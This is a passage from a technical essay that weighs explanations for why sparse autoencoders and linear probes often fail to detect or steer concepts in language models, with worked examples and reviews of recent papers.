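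SAEs don't always learn combined latents. Suppose there are two groups of three features, and features from both groups are active at once. An SAE needs nine latents to represent every pair across the groups but only six to represent the features separately, so a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate features. Proponents accept this, but they object that sparsity determines the outcome in both cases, when the right choice of latents depends on what the later layers use.

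A layer can also create misleading structure as a by-product of its own calculation. For example, ten neurons can each apply a ReLU to a scaled and shifted copy of a number $x$, and the next step can add up their outputs with fixed weights $w_{\text{out}}$ to approximate $x^2$. Only the direction $w_{\text{out}}$ affects the result, and the nine directions perpendicular to it have no effect. But nothing in an SAE's training objective favors $w_{\text{out}}$, and the same is true of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most.

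In a two-neuron version, the activation is $a = (\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$ and the output is $a_1 + a_2$, which equals $|x|$. A linear probe with weights $(1, -1)$ recovers $x$ exactly, including its sign, because $a_1 - a_2 = x$. But adding any multiple of $(1, -1)$ to the activation leaves the output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. If $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, this direction accounts for 73% of the variance, so PCA would rank it first. An SAE would probably learn one latent for positive $x$ and one for negative $x$. Both would be sparse and easy to describe, but neither is $|x|$, the quantity that the next step uses.

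In these small cases, the right direction can be read from the output weights. Superposition would make it much harder to find. Proponents imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. The average neuron then takes part in 20 functions, and the functions' ten-dimensional spaces overlap. Perhaps only one direction in each space affects the later layers. Latents for the other directions could still look meaningful, because they fire on inputs that involve the same function.

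The missing information exists elsewhere in the network. In the ten-neuron example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is exactly $w_{\text{out}}$ for every input, but computing that gradient requires $g$.

### Closeness in activations and closeness in outputs

Park and colleagues reach a similar view through geometry. They start from the principle that two activations should count as close if they lead to similar outputs. Linear methods usually rely on straight-line distance instead, often implicitly, and Park and colleagues see little reason to expect this distance to be the right one.

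Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, and let $u$ be the first token's score minus the second's. The probability of the first token is then $\sigma(u)$. Increasing $u$ from 0 to 2 raises this probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but an equal increase from 6 to 8 raises it only from 0.9975 to 0.9997.

The choice of distance matters for steering because it determines which change to the activation $h$ counts as smallest. Suppose a researcher wants to raise the probe's readout $w^\top h$ by a fixed amount while changing $h$ as little as possible. Under straight-line distance, the solution is to add a multiple of the probe vector $w$. Other distances generally give other directions.

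Park and colleagues call the usual practice of adding a probe vector to an activation a type mismatch. A probe vector is a rule for turning an activation into a number, so adding the two makes sense only if the space is Euclidean. Their alternative, dual steering, chooses the edit by its effect on the output distribution. Their results apply directly only to vectors that feed straight into a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), such as a language model's final activation. The principle extends to earlier layers, but $g$ is far more complicated there.

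### A fault that activations alone can correct

Activations alone are often enough to correct the mismatch between reading and writing directions that arises when concepts overlap. Let an activation have two coordinates,

$$h = s\,(1, 0) + n\,(1, 1) = (s + n,\; n),$$

where $s$ is the concept of interest and $n$ is something else. Let $s$ and $n$ be independent, each with variance 1. The best probe for $s$ is $w = (1, -1)$, and it is exact, because $w^\top h = (s + n) - n = s$. Adding $t$ times $w$ gives

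$$h + t\,w = (s + 2t)\,(1, 0) + (n - t)\,(1, 1).$$

This raises the readout of $s$ by $2t$ and also lowers that of $n$ by $t$. Adding $t\,(1, 0)$ changes $s$ alone.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same example for brain recordings, where $s$ is the brain signal of interest, $n$ is a distractor such as the heartbeat, and the coordinates are two measurement channels. The second channel contains no brain signal, but the best classifier gives it as large a weight as the first in order to subtract the heartbeat. The paper calls the classifier's weight vector a *filter* and the direction along which the signal appears in the data a *pattern*. A surgeon who mistook the filter for the pattern when locating the brain signal might operate in the wrong place.

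They also show how to get from a filter to its pattern. For a single linear readout, with $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations,

$$\text{pattern} = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

In the example,

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the denominator is 1, so the formula returns the correct writing direction. Everything in it comes from the activations and the probe, so a researcher can correct this fault without ever running $g$.

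The formula also helps explain why difference-of-means vectors steered better than probe weights in *AxBench*. For a yes-or-no label, the covariance between activation and label is proportional to the difference of means, so the correction turns the weights of a least-squares probe into the difference-of-means direction, up to a scale factor. This doesn't hold exactly for logistic probes, but much of the gap between the two methods may still come from the difference between filter and pattern.

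*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction to concept directions in neural networks. On simulated two-dimensional activations, the pattern recovered the true concept direction, while the classifier's weights pointed elsewhere. The classifier's direction also varied with the random seed and the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights), especially when data were scarce.

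Haufe's correction can also be viewed as a choice of distance. If $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$ measures the size of an edit $\delta$, the pattern is the direction that achieves a given readout with the smallest edit. By this measure, an edit is small if the activations often vary in its direction. The distance therefore comes from the data, unlike that of Park and colleagues, which comes from the output.

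The correction can fail even when the data fit the linear model. Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern is only as good as the decomposition behind it. If $s$ and $n$ had a correlation of 0.5, the probe would still be exact, but the formula would return $(1.5, 0.5)$, which is $(1, 0)$ plus half of $(1, 1)$. Adding this vector would raise $n$ along with $s$.

### A fault that they cannot correct

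Now take two networks with exactly the same activations, $h = (s + n,\; n)$. Network A outputs both $s$ and $n$. Network B outputs only the second coordinate, which is $n$. The same edits have different effects:

| Edit to the activation | Output of network A | Output of network B |
|---|---|---|
| Add $t\,(1, 0)$, the pattern | $s$ rises by $t$ | No change |
| Add $t\,(1, -1)$, the probe vector | $s$ rises by $2t$, $n$ falls by $t$ | $n$ falls by $t$ |

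The pattern has the effect the researcher wants in network A but no effect in network B, where the probe vector changes the output only through $n$. Someone who checked only whether the output changed could wrongly conclude both that B uses $s$ and that $w$ is the better steering vector for it.

A method that uses only activations must return the same direction for A and B, however much data it has and however it uses the covariance. The severity of the first fault also depends on $g$. If a network output only $s$, the probe vector would do no harm, because the change in $n$ would not affect the output.

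This is the best argument for the explanation, and its mathematics is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how often real networks resemble B. A researcher who knew $g$ could avoid trying to steer B through $s$, but still couldn't steer it that way, because B's output doesn't depend on $s$.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in terms of causal inference. A probe measures decodability, an association between activations and labels. Steering depends on the effect of an intervention, which an association doesn't establish. For example, an activation might predict whether a model will refuse a request because another concept, encoded in an earlier layer, influences both the activation and the refusal.

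Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. They give the analogy of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, networks A and B can be told apart only by editing the activation or inspecting the later layers.

Looking only at outputs leaves a different ambiguity. Near a given activation, a small edit $\delta$ has roughly the effect

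$$g(h + \delta) \approx g(h) + J\delta,$$

where the matrix $J$, the Jacobian, contains the sensitivity of each output to each coordinate of $h$. If $Ju = 0$, then adding $u$ to a steering vector makes no difference to its effect. In network B, for instance, $(1, -1)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(5, -1)$ all lower the output by the same amount. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that infinitely many distinct directions can have equivalent effects on a language model's behaviour. A vector that steers well may therefore be a poor guide to how the model represents the concept. So activations alone can't reveal which directions matter, and outputs alone can't reveal which of many equally effective directions the network normally uses.

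Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, suggest how a transformer might come to have such a problem. They use the term *predict/control discrepancy* for cases where the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best vector for steering it, and they cite four earlier papers that report one. They then imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

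$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1},$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix that behaves like a rotation. If toxic content lies along $v$ before this layer, it can lie along two directions afterwards: $v$ if the current word is toxic, and $Av$ if the previous word was.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless function word. The probe may learn only $Av$ and still predict toxicity well. But removing $Av$ may do little if the later layers rely more on whether the current word is toxic. The most effective edit would probably remove some mixture $c_1 v + c_2 Av$, with proportions that depend on $g$. An SAE might well have a latent for each direction, but its dictionary wouldn't give the proportions, so the researcher would have to find them by experiment. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative, and note that a probe can also pick up ordinary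 spurious correlations, which could produce the same discrepancy without this mechanism.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how closely a concept's representation aligns with the model's output and compares this score with the effect of difference-of-means steering. Across 24 families of yes-or-no concepts, the correlation between a concept's peak score and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in each of five models. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering affected them only at late layers (layer 22 in a Gemma model and layer 13 in an OLMo model).

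The unembedding, the final matrix that turns a vector into token scores, maps the steering direction to a change in each token's score. The proposed explanation is that steering works if these changes favour the target token.

These results are good evidence that readable concepts can fail to steer the model because of the computation after the cut. The correlation is less impressive than its size suggests, because the study measured success by the target token's probability, which alignment with the output should predict almost by definition. The unembedding is also only the last step of $g$, so a concept can affect the output through the layers in between even if it isn't aligned with the output where the edit is made.

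### Two versions of the claim

"Ignoring the later layers" can describe two different mistakes, one in fitting and one in application.

The fitting version of the claim is that the method learns the wrong directions because its loss omits the later layers, $g$. The colour-and-shape dictionary and the $x^2$ example illustrate this. The problem mainly affects SAEs, which have no labels, so the loss alone determines which directions they learn. The obvious remedy is to include the later layers in training, as end-to-end SAEs do.

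In the application version, the learned direction may be good for reading, but the mistake is to add it to the activation as though changes of equal length in any direction affected the output equally. Park and colleagues make this kind of argument, and the remedy is to keep the probe but change the edit. In the two-coordinate example, $w$ already reads $s$ without error, so including $g$ in the probe's loss could not make the probe a better detector.

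The application version can't explain why Smith and colleagues' SAE probes did worse on unseen jailbreaks, because a detector doesn't edit anything. The fitting version might explain it, if the directions that $g$ uses are also the more stable ones.

Both versions could explain the part of the steering failures that Haufe's correction can't fix. ReFT-r1 outperforms difference of means in *AxBench*, which is consistent with $g$ mattering, but the supervised steering vector scores poorly, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

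### Objections and replies

Critics have pointed out that the argument's examples show how a method could misread the activations, but not that this happens often in a trained language model. One critic tentatively concluded from existing results that by-products like those in the $x^2$ example do not overwhelm real SAEs. Critics also noted that a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction, which makes them a sensible place to start.

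Proponents concede that they have no conclusive argument, which leaves a wide range of views open. The most optimistic is that simple assumptions such as sparsity recover most of the model's features, and researchers can look at the later layers to settle the exceptions. The most pessimistic is that any dictionary fitted to one layer in isolation is actively misleading. Researchers currently work on an assumption close to the optimistic view. They decompose each layer first, then merge, adjust or discard features while working out how the layers connect. The invented examples can't show whether that assumption is correct.

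Several critics thought it would be enough to steer or ablate each feature and discard those with no effect on the output. Proponents agree that this gives some evidence, but a direction close to one of the model's features will also affect the output. A researcher who doesn't know what the correct edit should do can't easily tell such a direction from the feature itself. In Network B, for example, the probe vector for $s$ passes the test because of its effect on $n$.

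A more fundamental disagreement is about whether an SAE's features need to be the model's own. Some critics value SAEs because they give people a readable description. They think it is useful to know that a model represents red squares, even if the later layers treat "red" and "square" separately. A researcher could add up the effects of the "red square" and "red circle" latents to recover the effect of "red". One critic went further and argued that the model doesn't work in human concepts at all, so every description is a translation and none is uniquely correct.

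Proponents reply that the same defence would apply to individual neurons. The neurons describe a layer's activations with no reconstruction error, and every feature is some combination of them. Nobody considers this sufficient, because researchers still have to find the right combinations. If they need the later layers to do that, they have conceded the proponents' main point that ignoring those layers causes the failures.

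This reply is effective against the claim that a wrong dictionary is harmless because later analysis can repair it. It is weaker against the claim that readability is valuable in itself, since a person learns far more from "red square" than from a list of neuron values. It also does not settle whether SAE latents are readable, which some of these critics doubt. Readability isn't enough for steering and removal, because an edit has to act on the variables that the later layers use.

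Another critic questioned whether the proposed remedies would work. Crosscoders learn one dictionary for several layers, and transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input, so both use more than one set of activations. But suppose the data lie on a curve that the model doesn't use, and the next layer only rotates the plane containing it. The curve is then present before and after the layer, so a crosscoder trained on both sets of activations would still learn the curve's segments, and a transcoder would learn to predict the rotated segments from the originals.

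Proponents consider both methods a step in the right direction, but they doubt that any public technique in its basic form, including end-to-end SAEs, handles all of their examples. Including extra layers helps only if the training objective distinguishes information the model uses from information that is present but unused.

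## Other explanations of the same failures

Ignoring the later layers can't be the whole explanation, because dense probes and SAE probes both ignore them, but dense probes sometimes do better. The dense probe beat the SAE probes on unseen jailbreaks in the DeepMind study, and logistic regression often beat them on shifted data in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

Proponents could answer that the omission harms SAEs more because they have no labels to guide them, so knowing what the later layers use might help an SAE a lot but a probe very little. This is reasonable, but it makes the SAE's loss part of the explanation. Any change that made the SAE keep the relevant information would narrow the gap, whether or not it involved $g$.

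### Do the directions a model uses transfer better?

A bolder answer is that the directions a model uses hold up better when the data change.

Some early support came from Marks and Tegmark's 2023 work on truth directions, which separate a model's activations for true and false statements. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that Marks and Tegmark found difference-of-means directions to be better for causal interventions and more robust to changes in the data. But these two advantages may have separate causes. A difference of means doesn't use the covariance, so it can fit fewer accidental patterns in the training set, which could explain the robustness.

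Mallen and colleagues compared the same kinds of probe on a harder shift. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one addition task, the models learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained Bob. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe on a scale from following Bob's errors (0) to following the truth (1). Difference of means scored 0.69 and logistic regression 0.68. Difference of means did better on arithmetic but worse on sentiment and on judging whether one sentence implies another, so it had no general advantage.

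The probes mostly kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, where the model's answers did not. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes something similar in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Probes for the direction of cause and effect had accuracies of about 0.98 and 0.99, and lost 0.138 and 0.075 when moved to another dataset. The gap between the probes and the model's yes-or-no answers was over 0.40. A probe's direction can evidently transfer well to inputs where the model's answer doesn't follow it, although the model may use that direction for something else.

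*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) conflicts more directly with the proponents' answer. It compares truth directions that work across many domains with directions specific to one domain, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The domain-specific directions steered substantially better, although their average effect was small. The general directions should have steered best if the directions a model uses were also the ones that transfer best. The study suggests that general directions may be good enough for monitoring, but that steering seems to need specific ones.

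Sometimes a probe may fail because no good direction exists. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task separated true from false factual statements with a mean AUROC of 0.96, but a probe trained on a second one generalized only weakly. Instructing the model to judge truth improved transfer in some cases. No truth direction generalized to the harder tasks, where activations for true and false statements remained highly entangled, and knowing $g$ would not make those activations linearly separable.

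The best evidence on the other side comes from an older paper, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which searched the language model Alpaca for subspaces with a particular causal role. It tested each subspace by swapping its contents between two inputs and checking whether the output changed as predicted. When random text was added before the prompt, the best success rate of these swaps fell by only 2%. So causally chosen subspaces can be robust, but without ordinary probes for comparison, it isn't clear that they are more robust than the directions such probes find.

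A direct test would be to train two detectors on the same examples, with one restricted to directions that affect the output, and compare them on new data. None of these studies did that. The proponents' answer could still be right, but it has little support so far.

### Concepts that a linear probe cannot separate

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures to superposition instead. They accept that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, $h = \sum_j c_j v_j$, but point out that each $c_j$ need not be a linear function of $h$. When there are more concepts than activation dimensions, a boundary that is flat in concept space may not be flat in activation space.

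Take three concepts in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad v_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

Concept strengths run from 0 to 1, and at most two concepts are active at once. Suppose the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The task is to predict whether $c_1 > 0.5$. The probe $w = (1, 1/\sqrt3)$ gives $w^\top h = c_1 - c_3$, which classifies the training data perfectly because concept 3 is always absent when concept 1 is present.

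When concepts 1 and 3 appear together with strengths 0.9 and 0.6, the probe's output is 0.3, so it misses concept 1. If both strengths are uniformly distributed, it misses three quarters of the cases in which $c_1 > 0.5$. No other linear probe gets every case right. The strengths $(0.51, 1, 0)$ and $(0.51, 0, 1)$ should both be classified as positive, but a linear probe that does this also classifies the point halfway between their activations as positive. That point is the activation for $(0.01, 0, 0)$, which should be negative.

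A nonlinear method can still recover the strengths exactly from the activation $h$, given the three directions and the limit of two active concepts. The directions sum to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves $h$ unchanged. For example, $(0.9, 0, 0.6)$ and $(1, 0.1, 0.7)$ give the same $h$, but only the first has at most two active concepts.

The theory of compressed sensing says when this works in general. It requires the matrix $V$, whose columns are the $v_j$, to roughly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors:

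$$(1-\delta)\lVert c\rVert^2 \le \lVert Vc\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert c\rVert^2, \qquad \delta < 1,$$

for every $c$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. The difference between two codes with $k$ active concepts has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so two different codes can't produce the same activation. Random directions satisfy the condition once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k \ln(m/k)$, where $m$ is the number of concepts. Linear recovery needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with $k^2$.

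For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000. These estimates are only illustrative, because they were calculated with the unknown constants set to 1. They are also for recovering *all* the concepts, and a model could keep a few important ones free of interference.

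### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

An SAE is nonlinear, so it might seem to be the remedy. But its encoder has to infer the latent strengths with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, using weights fitted to the training data. Barin Pacela and colleagues call this amortised inference. The alternative is to solve a separate problem for each activation:

$$\min_{z}\; \tfrac12\lVert h - W_{\text{dec}}\,z\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

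The FISTA algorithm starts with every latent's strength at zero and repeatedly adjusts the strengths to reduce the error, shrinking small ones to zero. If two latents overlap, increasing one reduces how much of the other is needed, and later steps correct for this. A standard encoder computes all the strengths in one step, so it can't make this correction. The *amortisation gap* is the resulting loss of accuracy, which should grow when concepts appear in new combinations.

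The researchers tested this on synthetic activations with known concepts. Whenever concept 1 was active, the concepts active with it came from one half of the remaining concepts in training and from the other half in the OOD test. With the true dictionary, FISTA predicted whether $c_1 > 0.5$ with an OOD accuracy of about 0.97, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. When FISTA had to learn its own dictionary, its accuracy was 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the activations. With more concepts, it was less accurate than the probe. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the activations at any size.

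Two versions of a paper by Barin Pacela and colleagues give different main causes for the failures. In the conference proceedings abstract, they write that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that per-sample inference substantially improves out-of-distribution performance even with an SAE's dictionary. In the abstract of a manuscript they describe as a slight update of the published one, they attribute the failures to the dictionary instead. They write that SAE dictionaries point in substantially wrong directions and that replacing the encoder with FISTA, a per-sample inference method, does not close the gap.

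Both could be right about improvement, since a change can help a lot without closing a gap, but they can't both be right about which error is largest. The updated manuscript is also inconsistent on this. Its main text says that swapping the encoder does not meaningfully improve recovery, while one appendix reports consistent gains, largest on out-of-distribution data, and another still calls the encoder the bottleneck.

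The detailed results suggest that the main cause of failure depends on the type of SAE and the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, TopK SAEs learned good directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones), but only about half of the latents they activated were correct. Per-sample inference with a TopK dictionary recovered the concepts with a correlation of about 0.87, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the SAE's own codes in a separate experiment. The encoder therefore seems to be the main problem for TopK SAEs with 100 concepts. With 5,000 concepts, every method learned poor directions, with similarities of about 0.2 to 0.35, and no inference procedure can make up for that.

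The differences were much smaller on real language models. Sparse coding with its own learned dictionary averaged 95.79% accuracy on eight text-classification datasets with activations from Gemma-2-2B, compared with 95.62% for a linear probe and 94.63% for a TopK SAE. These were ordinary held-out tests, because no public benchmark withholds combinations of natural-language concepts. The OOD part of the argument therefore remains untested outside simulations.

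Superposition can explain why SAE probes and dense probes both fail on new combinations of concepts. It fits the DeepMind result less well, because the dense probe was still nearly perfect on harmful requests inside unseen jailbreaks. Those requests are new combinations, so superposition might cause a linear probe to fail on them. Perhaps the model's direction for harmful intent overlaps unusually little with its directions for other concepts.

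For detection, this explanation competes with the one based on $g$, since FISTA with the true dictionary succeeded in a simulation that had no later layers. For steering, both explanations can be true, since a researcher with a correct dictionary still wouldn't know which of its directions affect the output.

### SAEs that miss the features they should find

SAEs may also fail at the task researchers built them for. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with any decoder direction was above 0.8.

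When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

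This bias towards frequent features could explain some of the poor detection results. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so an SAE trained on it may have no latents for them. This explanation fits DeepMind's finding that further training on chat data closed about half the gap.

Real activations come with no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. One kind had random decoder directions that training could not change. Another had a frozen random encoder. In a third, each decoder direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The comparison covered four standard tests:

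| Test | Handicapped SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detection with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire. The results therefore show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, but they don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

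Missing features would hurt detection, steering and removal, so this explanation could cover any of the SAE failures, but it doesn't apply to ordinary probes. It weakens the claim that SAEs fail *because* their loss omits $g$, since TopK recovered nearly every feature in the simpler simulation without using information from later layers. But the simulation built its activations from the features the SAE was meant to find. Proponents of the first explanation doubt that a real model's features can be identified from its activations in this way.

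### When one direction dominates the activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, identify a more specific fault. Many language models produce a few enormous values, confined to a few coordinates and token positions. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values concentrate 70–99.9% of the variance in a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

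A TopK SAE can reconstruct this component in many ways. Suppose PC1 is $(1, 0)$. One latent along $(1, 0)$ reproduces it, but so do two latents along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with a strength of about 0.83, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions have zero error and fit within the budget of 64 active latents. TopK does not penalize the latents' strengths, so which solution an SAE learns depends on its random starting weights.

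Ablating one latent of such a pair leaves $(0.5, -0.67)$ or $(0.5, 0.67)$, which has a large component absent from the original activation. This damages the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

Some critics of the first explanation had proposed ablating each latent and keeping those that change the output. In this case, an ablation test that ran the later layers mostly selected latents that were accidents of the training run. Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of each top latent's contribution outside PC1 caused 88–100% of the damage, which supports the broken-cancellation explanation.

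The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. Let $\rho$ be PC1's share of the variance, $U_1$ the fraction of it that the SAE fails to explain, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained fraction of everything else. Then

$$U_{\text{total}} = \rho\,U_1 + (1-\rho)\,U_{\text{rest}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct the first principal component (PC1) almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{rest}} \approx U_{\text{total}}/(1-\rho)$, where $U_{\text{total}}$ is the unexplained fraction of the total variance, $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1, and $\rho$ is PC1's share of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. A researcher who saw only the 99.96% would have little reason to suspect that the SAEs had missed a concept.

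Delisle and Tan's repair uses only activations. They removed the first principal component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Inserting the reconstruction into the model also did up to 44% less harm. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on latent strengths also raised recurrence, from 6.4% to 94.9%.

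This fault probably doesn't explain the main failures in detection and steering. DeepMind, Kantamneni and colleagues, and *AxBench* all relied mainly on Gemma 2 models, which were the exceptions in Delisle and Tan's study. There, 87% of the top latents recurred across runs in Gemma-2-2B and 92% in Gemma-2-9B. The fault matters more for studies that choose latents by ablation in other models, where it can occur alongside neglect of $g$.

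### What a high probe score shows

A high score on an ordinary probe may be weak evidence of how the network organises its activations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from a known result about random features. If a network computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity. A probe can then find that quantity even though the network has learned nothing about it.

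A linear probe can recover information from a network that has not been trained. In one experiment, a small network received inputs that depended on two hidden numbers. When the network had random, untrained weights and a width of about 100, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as well as it did from a fully trained network. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so a probe has many more to combine.

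To tell the cases apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction in reverse and asked how much of the activations' variance the hidden numbers explain:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(c)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}h\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat h(c)$ is the best linear prediction of the activation from the quantities $c$. If $h = (s, 3n)$, with $s$ and $n$ independent and of variance 1, a probe reads $s$ exactly, but $s$ explains only a tenth of the variance of $h$.

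At a width of 1,024, the random network had a reverse score of about 0.2. Training raised this to 0.78 without weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and to 0.99 with it. The forward score was 1.000 in both trained networks. Six pretrained vision models had more structure than a random network, but far less than they would have if the hidden factors dominated their activations.

Random networks also did worse on OOD data at small and moderate widths, which could explain why some probes with excellent held-out scores fail later. But reverse prediction isn't a reliable guide to OOD performance, since the networks trained with and without weight decay did equally well on OOD data. *Beyond Decodability* reports a related pattern in vision models trained from scratch. Their features were often linearly decodable but lacked the linear structure needed to generalize to new combinations. That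 structure appeared only when the training data were diverse. Neither study tested language models.

A concept with a low reverse score can still be important, because later layers can put large weights on a direction with little variance. In a language model with massive activations, most concepts will explain almost none of the variance. A researcher still needs $g$ to find out whether the model uses the concept. This explanation therefore supports the first one more than it competes with it. Both imply that a probe can read something the model doesn't use, which would account for some steering failures. But this explanation doesn't account for dense probes beating SAE probes. The web-agent study also shows that some readable directions do have large effects.

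### Noise in the measurements

Some apparent failures and successes may be measurement errors. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, by checking whether scores were repeatable, improved as an SAE trained, and tracked the ground truth on synthetic data.

Two ablation-based tests did badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It then measures how much the bias falls after ablating the SAE latents most associated with gender. Targeted Probe Perturbation ablates latents tied to one class, such as one profession, and checks whether probes for the other classes are unaffected.

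When these tests ablated 500 latents, their scores fell as SAEs trained, as though untrained SAEs were better. Scores on the first test still fell for two of four SAEs at its usual setting of 10 latents. When the second test was run repeatedly on the same SAE with 50 latents, the standard deviation of its scores was 23% of their average. Conclusions about removing information are therefore especially uncertain when they rest on these tests. However, the tests measure the effect of removal on probes, not on the model's output.

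The detection tests were much more repeatable. In the most repeatable one, modelled on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, a difference of about 0.008 between two single runs is large enough to trust when the test uses five latents. In the smaller detection test from the original SAEBench, the difference must be 0.035 when the test uses one latent. The gap of 0.03 between ordinary and handicapped SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' detection results is about that size, so the two may have scored similarly partly because the test can't reliably detect small differences.

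Even the best detection test separated similar SAEs poorly. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starts. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best for each random start, so researchers who pick an SAE design from one such comparison may be choosing by luck.

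Noise can therefore account for small differences between SAEs. It probably doesn't explain the large gaps in *AxBench*, which this audit didn't cover, or the consistent lack of benefit across Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets. It is compatible with every other explanation but makes them harder to test, because a real improvement from including $g$ could go unnoticed on a poor benchmark.

A repeatable test can also measure the wrong thing. In a comment on the DeepMind results, Marks argued that sparse probes might not generalize better than dense ones even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly. In his view, the experiment tested an idea about classifiers more than about SAEs, namely that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. A DeepMind researcher replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap between sparse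 and dense probes on this task suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own concept, "schmarmful intent", which overlaps almost completely with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. Such a latent would score lower than a dense probe trained on the benchmark's labels but still predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter proposed predicting the model's later behaviour rather than the benchmark's labels, such as whether the model will refuse a request after reading part of it.

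## Whether information that can be read out is also used

If probes and SAEs fail because their training ignores the later layers, they must often pick out information that those layers don't use or use in some other way. The two-network example shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens in trained networks. Failed steering, as in *Detection Without Correction*, is weak evidence of this because the edit may have been a bad one. A better test is to find a concept in the activations, delete or replace it, and see whether the output changes.

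### Deleting what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). If a model uses a property, deleting that property from the activations should make the model worse at its task. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, and six properties of words, such as part of speech and whether a word starts a phrase.

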